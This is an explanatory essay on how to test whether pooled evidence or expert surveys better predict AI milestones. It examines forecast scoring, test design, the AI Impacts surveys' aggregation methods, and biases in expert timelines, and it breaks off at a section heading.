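# Pooled evidence and expert opinion as predictors of AI progress

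## The claim, and what it would take to prove it

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will gain new abilities, and how likely they are to gain them by a given year. Forecasters use two main methods. One is an expert survey, in which AI researchers give dates or probabilities for future AI abilities. The other is to base a forecast on indicators, which are measurements that forecasters treat as signs of progress, such as test scores, computing power or revenue.

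In a Forbes column of 6 May 2025, the AI columnist Lance Eliot proposed a way to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, loosely, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He suggested using six streams of evidence: AI technology, neuroscience, economic effects, expert opinion, research trends and regulation. He called agreement among these different kinds of evidence "convergence of evidence" and claimed that it will predict AGI's arrival better than scientific consensus.

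Expert opinion is one of the six streams, so the comparison is between experts alone and a pool that includes them. A pool is a single forecast that combines several forecasts or sources under a stated rule. The comparison somewhat favors the pool, because whoever builds it can always give the experts all the weight and match their performance. The other streams can still make the pool worse if the builder weights them badly, which seems quite possible. It isn't obvious what a new AI law or a finding about the brain implies about a date, and somebody has to turn it into a probability before the pool can use it.

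The people who run expert surveys do not recommend relying on experts alone either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and conclude that decision-makers must combine "various noisy methods", including trend extrapolation, economic models, forecasting markets and expert judgement. The dispute is over whether the extra sources make the forecast more accurate, and by how much.

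### Three claims in one

The statement that convergence will outdo consensus runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

It may mean that measured trends beat experts. To check this, somebody extends the past growth of an indicator under a fixed rule, notes when it crosses a threshold, and compares that date with what experts said about the same threshold. Nobody pools anything. A clean win for the trends would even be a little awkward for Eliot, because it would raise the question of why expert opinion belongs among the six streams at all. (There is an answer: a weaker source can improve a pool if its errors differ from those of the stronger one.)

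The claim may mean that a pool beats its best member. This is much harder than beating the typical member, and it is easy to mistake evidence that a pool beats its typical member for evidence that it beats its best. Eliot may not need the claim to be this strong, because a pool could lose to its best member on every test and still be the sensible choice if nobody could have identified that member beforehand.

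The claim may instead mean that agreement among sources raises confidence. How much it should rise depends almost entirely on whether the sources are independent. Suppose someone gives even odds that AGI is near, and each of six streams of evidence shows a sign that is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If the six signs are independent, the odds double six times, to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If five of the streams only repeat the sixth, which would look the same, the odds double once, to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

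In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and take some confidence from the fact that all of them have moved towards earlier dates. But they also note a circularity in the investment figures, because the companies that spend most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other. They add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Accordingly, they rate the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific predicted date as a weak one.

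### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

The three claims can be tested only if the forecasts are about the same event, and often they are not. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions that forecasters use for AGI or something close to it. Their own definition, which resembles the wording in OpenAI's charter, is systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Another compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A third, "transformative AI", requires a change in society at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

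The 2023 survey asked about two milestones and avoided the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and for less money. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

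The survey's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, and its date for FAOL was 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The two sound like nearly the same event, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. If machines met both definitions in 2050, a commentator could call the survey nearly right or 66 years off, depending on which date they quoted.

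The problem is worse for AGI, because definitions set different thresholds. A machine that does every task better than people (HLMI) also does most economically valuable work (AGI in OpenAI's charter), but the reverse does not hold. So the probability of HLMI by 2030 can never be higher than the probability of the charter's AGI by then. A forecaster who gives 20% to HLMI and another who gives 60% to the charter's AGI may agree about everything. If the charter's AGI then arrives in 2029 and HLMI does not, it would be a mistake to mark the first forecaster down.

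Forecasts can also be about different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

These distinctions are easy to lose. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted by language models and revised by human researchers, say in their summary that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey's instructions exclude that requirement. Elsewhere they set the survey's numbers beside an older and much weaker definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires machines only to do *most* professions as well as a typical human. If specialists can make these mistakes,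 a loose comparison of "AGI timelines" deserves little trust.

### How to score a forecast

A resolved question is a forecasting question whose answer is now known. The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

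If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and the event happens, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the first has the lower score.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure. He wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and squaring the errors achieves this. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which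 simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so shading a forecast above or below *q* makes the expected score worse.

The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove, so a single question proves little. If the true chance was 20%, the forecaster who said 60% was badly wrong, but he still comes out ahead one time in five. Over ten unrelated questions of the same kind, the chance that he is ahead falls to about 3%.

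Calibration, a separate matter, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely occur. Brier gave an early example of poor calibration, a series of 85 forecasts in which it rained only half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, as Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% about events that happen 20% of the time, is overconfident at both ends but has an expected score of about 0.18. Someone who says 50% about everything, on a set where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, and lower is better. The overconfident forecaster is more accurate because he can tell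 likely events from unlikely ones. But anyone who relies on his 95% to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile will overestimate the chance of the event. Wang and colleagues report calibration separately by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with the share of events that occurred.

The same arithmetic shows how weak the easy version of the pooling claim is. Forecasts of 20% and 60% average to 40%. If the event happens, the average forecast scores 0.36, while the two forecasters' own scores average 0.40. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. Because the score squares the error, an average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it scores strictly better whenever they disagree. This holds even if the forecasters have no skill. The average can still score worse than the best member, who scores 0.16 here if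 the event happens.

*Kairosis* (2024) reports that across 650 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast scored 0.138 and the individual forecasts averaged 0.179, where lower is better. The median did solidly better than the typical forecast, which was not quite certain in advance because the guarantee for averages does not strictly cover medians. The result does not show whether the crowd beat its best forecasters.

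### A fair test

To compare a pool with experts, a tester needs forecasts from both on the same large set of questions, made on the same date and under rules fixed in advance. Each condition guards against a particular error that could make the wrong side appear to win.

"The same questions" means that both sides answer all of them. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns against comparing raw Brier scores among people who choose what to forecast, because someone can get a low score by picking easy questions. It suggests comparing each forecaster with the others on the same question instead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that even with this kind of comparison, a forecaster who wants the best average score relative to the crowd should sometimes skip a question when she knows the exact probability, because answering one on which the crowd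 is already nearly right would worsen her average.

The forecasts must also date from the same time, because later forecasters know more. People often compare the Metaculus forecast for AGI, which stood at about 2033 in early 2026, with the survey's 2047 for HLMI. The comparison fails both this condition and the previous one, because the survey's answers date from October 2023 and Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. We therefore can't tell from the 14-year difference whether crowds or experts forecast better.

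The choice of questions can also introduce hindsight. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for AI systems that make forecasts in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but it applies to any forecaster. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and means to grade the answer on the spot. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled yet. The same error can easily affect tests of AI forecasts, since a question like "Will AI do this by 2040?" can resolve yes before 2040 but not no. A tester who scores only the resolved questions will therefore collect the milestones that came early, and people who predicted slow progress will look less accurate than they are. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of scoring. They think it is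 better still to collect forecasts on open questions and wait.

A rule fixed in advance has to specify how the question resolves. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a question dated 1 July 2026 asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter, and names the official release that will settle it. The threshold comes mechanically from earlier data, so nobody can adjust it to suit the outcome. However, they wrote some questions in their first release when they could already see the outcomes. For trends and pools, the method must also be fixed in advance, because an analyst who can choose the starting year, the shape of the curve or the weights after seeing the result can make almost any method win.

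The need for many questions is harder to meet than it looks, because the answers to questions about AI are correlated. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next American presidential election is a coin toss, but picks a winner anyway and answers every question about politics in 2025 as if that guess were certain. The forecaster will do very badly if the guess is wrong, but half the time it will be right, giving them an excellent record and a much better chance of topping the ranking than honest probabilities would. Assuming that AI progress will be fast is the same kind of bet. Fifty questions about test scores over the same two years may amount to only a handful of independent trials, and a forecaster who was bullish during a period of fast progress could get nearly all of them right.

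No forecast of AGI had resolved when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so any test available now has to use nearer milestones, such as a given score on a named benchmark by a set date. They note that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short-range, precisely worded questions may be poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. A win on the nearer milestones would therefore support Eliot's claim about AGI only as far as skill at predicting them carries over to predicting AGI.

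## How the 2023 AI Impacts survey turned answers into dates

Grace and colleagues calculated the survey's date of 2047 for HLMI from three rough numbers that each respondent gave. They fitted a curve to each person's numbers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. They could reasonably have done several of these steps differently, and some alternatives move the date by decades.

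AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

### Who answered

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The smaller 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part, or 17%.

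The survey's 15% response rate is fairly normal for its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. It matters more whether respondents hold different views from the people who didn't reply. If researchers who expect dramatic progress were keener to take part, the dates would be too early, and inviting more people would not fix that.

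The team tried to prevent this partly by paying respondents, hoping that money would attract people whatever their opinions. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and when the paid group replied at a much higher rate, it extended the offer to everybody. The team also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". However, the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so recipients could have found out more.

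Afterwards the team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps distort the dates only if the underrepresented groups have different expectations, and the team mostly found no significant evidence that they do. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known. The lower response rate in Asia suggests that their true share is roughly 46%, in which case correcting for it would make the date less than a year earlier.

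This kind of check can't detect differences of opinion between people who match on the characteristics it compares. The best evidence on those differences is indirect. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an ideological stake in the subject did not dominate the sample. That seems right, but it also means that more than nine in ten respondents made forecasts without having thought a great deal about timing. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes and covered much else besides timing. The introduction to the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), asked people to "just give us your current best guesses", and that is probably what respondents gave.

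### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked about the timing of each milestone in two ways. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a slip from an earlier round that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

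A consistent respondent would describe the same beliefs under either wording. The team assigned the wordings at random, so the two halves of the sample should hold similar views on average, and a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

People who gave years predicted HLMI much sooner than people who gave probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from the 2023 round. The median answer among people who gave years was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the median among people who gave probabilities was a 30% chance over the same period. When Grace and colleagues ran the full calculation on each group separately, the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away (2040) for the group that gave years and 34 years away (2057) for the group that gave probabilities. *2022 ai expert survey results*,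 an early account of the 2022 round, reports the same pattern, with 29 years for the first group and 46 for the second.

So 2047 lies between two quite different answers. Grace and colleagues weight the two wordings equally because they do not know which gives more accurate forecasts. This seems reasonable, but if one wording turned out to be better, the best estimate from the same respondents would move by seven to ten years.

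The team also kept the questionnaire short by showing people different milestones. Their HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 people and their FAOL date on answers from 774. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes their own jobs.

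### From three answers to a curve

The team first cleaned the data. It discarded about 8% of the answers about timing because they were incomplete, non-numerical, or impossible, meaning that the probability of having reached a milestone fell as time went on. When a question asked for a number of years and someone wrote "2033", the team read it as 10. It entered "never" as 100 million years.

The next step was to turn each person's three points into a full curve. Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. (These happen to be the median answers from people who gave years.) Grace and colleagues used a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Its formula for the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

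F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Only two numbers can vary: the shape *k*, which controls how the curve bends, and the scale θ, which stretches it along the time axis. A computer tries values of both until the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities add up to as little as possible.

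For the invented respondent, a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years are close to the best fit. The curve then gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 years and 89.5% at 50 years, compared with the respondent's answers of 10%, 50% and 90%. It also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as 24% by 2033.

In the last step, the team averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. Suppose there are only two other respondents, a sceptic whose curve reaches 50% around 2124 and an optimist whose curve reaches it in 2030.

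| | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2053 | By 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 24% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| Optimist | 63% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Average | 29% | 47% | 58% | 70% |

The average passes 50% around 2045, and that year would be the headline.

Averaging probabilities instead of dates keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result. In the survey data, the mean answer to "in how many years will there be a 90% chance of HLMI?" was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. One "never" in every 200 or so answers, entered as 100 million years, is enough to raise the mean that much. In an average of probabilities, someone who says "never" contributes 0% to every year.

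A drawback of averaging probabilities is that the final curve mixes two kinds of doubt. The average would rise slowly if each researcher were unsure about the date, but also if each were certain and they disagreed. If half were sure HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were sure it would arrive in 2100, the average would stay at exactly 50% for the 70 years in between. One more respondent in either group would then determine whether the "50% date" was 2030 or 2100.

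### The dates and the spread behind them

The results of the first three rounds for a 50% chance were:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the average curve reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the second shift among respondents who gave years and found it much too large to be chance. The wider pool of venues doesn't seem to explain it, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like the rest. ChatGPT's release between the two rounds is the obvious explanation, although the survey can't confirm it.

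Still, opinions changed less than the 13-year shift suggests. Among people who gave probabilities in 2023, the average chance of HLMI was 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40, so it rose by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, adding a dozen or so points to everyone's probability is enough to bring the 50% date forward by 13 years. The 10% date, around which the probability rises faster, moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

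The answers about narrower milestones also suggest a more modest shift. AI Impacts asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, even though the date for HLMI, which includes every task, had moved 14 years earlier.

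Grace and colleagues also derived a date for human-level AI without asking for one. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. The method extrapolates a trend from expert judgement and ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

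Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Among respondents who gave years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, or 2030 to 2073. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

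The published charts draw a narrow band around the average curve, which can make respondents seem to agree more than they did. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might change with a different sample of respondents. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was nearly four times as large, and Grace and colleagues point out that respondents' views had not converged.

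*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that AI experts are not forecasting experts, and acknowledges that when answers differ this much, few of them can be close to the truth. The average could still be good, because averages of many noisy guesses have often been fairly accurate in other fields. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most respondents share. The gap between the two wordings shows that at least one such error exists, because changing the question shifted a whole group's answers the same way. A sample ten times larger would have measured that gap more precisely but not removed it.

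### What changes when someone else does the sums

Adamczewski reran the 2023 calculation with different choices at each step. AI Impacts published his report and plans to use his code for later rounds. He made two changes to the arithmetic and two to what the headline result covers.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
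| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of curve matters least, although the objection to the gamma curve is a good one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through all three points a respondent gave. In roughly the worst 15% of cases, it matched two of the points but fit the third poorly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared-gap rule treats this as a small miss of ten percentage points, but it reduces the chance that the milestone has not been reached by then from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, as well as the gamma curve with a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.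 Neither changed the average much, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median has a much larger effect. For each year, he took the middle value of everyone's probabilities. In the table of three invented respondents, this is always the first respondent's. The median reaches 50% in 2043, close to the mean's 2045. But it reaches 80% around 2061, whereas the mean doesn't get there until about 2108, because the sceptic's low probabilities hold it down. The median also starts lower, at 24% in 2033 against the mean's 29%, because the optimist's high probability raises only the mean.

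In the real data too, using the median instead of the mean makes the forecast reach low probabilities later and high probabilities earlier, so it looks more confident. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either the HLMI or the FAOL forecast does with the mean. Merging alone could not explain the earlier date, because the average of two curves must reach 80% between the dates at which each curve does.

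FAOL shows why the choice is awkward. The median probability respondents gave for FAOL within 20 years was 2%, but the mean was 12% because a minority gave high probabilities. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. This split makes the average curve nearly flat, so it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The flatness also makes the 50% date sensitive to small differences in processing, which could easily explain why his rerun of the original method gave 2110 when Grace and colleagues had published 2116.

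He rates his own confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and there are other methods. One is to take the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying them together and taking a root), where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives extreme forecasts more weight. The ordinary average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and it only falls to 5.05% if the second forecast drops to 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Whether that is better depends on whether people who say 0.1% know something or are just overconfident. In any case, the method doesn't work on this survey, because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole result zero.

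Adamczewski's other choices hardly change the separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, but merging the two with equal weight into one forecast gives 2073. He argues that they are two wordings of one question and that publishing them separately invites readers to pick the one they like. To test this, he looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He adds that Grace and colleagues can hardly object to merging, since they already merge the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree badly.

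His argument about headlines is reasonable, and he is surely right that 2047 gets more attention than it deserves. Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is a less convincing way to get a forecast that somebody can score. The fixed-year and fixed-probability questions describe the same event in the same words, so merging them leaves a forecast about that event. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and respondents may have read them as different events, in which case 2073 is a forecast of neither. Anyone who wants to compare the experts with a trend or a pool would do better to keep HLMI and FAOL separate and choose between mean and median in advance. Otherwise the same answers can yield a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on the analyst.

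He is most confident about his last change, which requires no arithmetic. He suggests replacing the narrow confidence band with the range that contains the middle half of respondents. For the automation of all tasks or occupations, that range is 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. He would also drop the single 50% date and say that the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

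### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, surveying over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Its *FAQ* on methods, published in October 2025, describes the rounds as very similar. The report came out in September 2026.

In 2023, AI Impacts added a task in which an AI system has to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no further help from people. In that year's survey, the average curve for this task reached 50% after 27 years, or in 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median estimate from December 2024 as about 2054. The two figures may not come from identical calculations, so the four-year difference means little, but there is no sign that researchers moved the date earlier during a year of rapid progress in AI. Todd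 dates the first AI solution of a Millennium Prize problem to September 2026, the month the survey report came out.

Publication delay is a practical weakness of surveys as a source of forecasts. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the most recent large survey they could cite was from October 2023. Newer answers already existed, but for 21 months nobody outside the project could include them in a pool. By contrast, a forecaster who uses test scores or a prediction market can update within days of a new model's release.

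## Known biases in expert forecasts of AI

Slow publication makes a survey less useful but does not make its answers wrong. Other problems do distort the answers, and the serious ones are errors that many experts share. Researchers have a fair idea of the direction and size of some of these errors, so a user can correct for them, but nobody knows even the direction of others.

### Wording

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused only by the wording of a question. The largest candidate in AI forecasting is the 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample.

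Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might explain it. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Only the FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, which seems the likelier cause. Someone who has just tried to imagine a robot surgeon has particular obstacles in mind, whereas the HLMI question's "every task" is abstract, which makes obstacles easier to overlook.

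The answers about single occupations fit this explanation. Respondents gave later 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than human workers could presumably do a surgeon's job.

Asking experts for probabilities instead of years moves the HLMI date by 17 years, and it also affects forecasts of narrower milestones. In the answers about retail salespeople that Adamczewski examined, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%. Among respondents who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043.

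The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". He thinks people with no settled opinion make one up on the spot, influenced by the wording. That would be unsurprising in a survey where few respondents had thought much about timing. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave example odds of rare events.

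Asking about occupations, or asking for probabilities, produces later dates, but nobody knows which wording produces more accurate ones. AI Impacts assigns the wordings at random, which measures the effect but doesn't remove it. Averaging the two groups' answers only gives a date in between. Adamczewski points out that respondents entered numbers and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to them. A survey could show people that curve, along with the answer it implies to the other version of the question, and let them revise their answers. This would at least make each person's forecasts consistent, though some people would probably just defend their first number.

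### Who becomes an expert, and who replies

People who think AI is promising are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that expert forecasts would therefore be too early even if every expert replied to a survey.

The main evidence on selection bias is a collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed in *How We're Predicting AI* and AI Impacts later cleaned up. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date for human-level AI in predictions made from 2000 onwards was 2033 among researchers who worked specifically on AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The gap could arise because optimists choose the more ambitious field, but the AGI researchers might also have known something the others didn't. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on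 the bias. Even that limit is uncertain, because the two groups had only 13 and 16 members.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts. In its first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. If a career in AI selected strongly for optimism, the economists should have been visibly more cautious. (Economists who agree to join a panel on AI may of course be enthusiasts too.)

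Selection can also happen when researchers decide whether to respond, and people disagree about how much this matters for the AI Impacts survey, which had a 15% response rate. Critics think that researchers with little interest in AI's long-term future mostly ignored the invitation, and they point out that some medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%. Defenders ask how much response rates would have to differ between interested and uninterested researchers to change the result.

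Suppose half the respondents expect HLMI before a certain year. If researchers with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of all researchers invited would be 40%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 25%. The largest differences in response rates AI Impacts found between groups it could identify, such as academics and people in industry, were factors of around 1.5 to 1.6. A factor of three seems too high for an invitation as vague as the survey's. With a factor of 1.5, the average probability for that year would fall by at most ten percentage points, and probably by about five, which would delay the 50% date by about a decade or less.

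Non-response is probably a smaller problem than wording, but critics are right that nobody has measured how non-respondents' views differ. Surveyors could check by following up much more persistently with a small random sample of researchers and comparing their forecast dates with those of the other respondents.

Selection bias is stronger when people volunteer predictions in public, because someone who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that far more people answer a survey when asked than volunteer a prediction. It compares several older surveys with public statements by similar people and finds that the surveys gave somewhat later dates, by roughly a decade at most. The pattern did not hold for every group. One set of interviews with AI researchers gave 2062, while similar people's public statements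 gave 2051, but the same interviewer's AGI researchers gave 2031, slightly earlier than the 2033 from public statements. Dates collected from headlines are therefore likely to be a bit too early, and a survey is the obvious remedy.

### Research skill and forecasting skill

Building AI systems is a different skill from predicting when others will build better ones. According to psychological research summarised by Armstrong and Sotala, experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and badly at unique tasks where feedback comes late or never. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 2050 may have retired before anyone can check, and won't get a second attempt. Armstrong and Sotala list task properties linked to good expert performance and find that only one clearly favours AI forecasts, namely that people expect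 errors.

They also distinguish progress that needs effort and money from progress that needs new ideas. People can often estimate how long a large engineering job will take, but not when somebody will have an insight. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The distinction may not be stable, though, because if more computing power can produce ideas, effort and money can solve some of the problems that used to need insight.

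Experts' general reputation as bad forecasters doesn't establish how well they predict AI progress. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) observes that experts predicted the Higgs boson and routinely predict chemical reactions and the movements of planets and stars. AI timelines look more like the areas where experts fail, but AI Impacts had not investigated how badly experts do there.

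One response is to ask superforecasters instead, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses a forecasting tournament on existential risks, notes that they earned this record mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. There is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or distant dates. It therefore isn't obvious that their skill at forecasting makes up for knowing less about AI than researchers do.

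Lack of forecasting skill makes individual answers noisier and more sensitive to wording and to numbers other people have mentioned, but it isn't known to bias them in a particular direction. Better survey design can help somewhat. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the question into parts and practising on related questions that resolve sooner. LEAP asks many questions about 2030 as well as 2040, so its members will at least get some feedback.

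### Money and reputation

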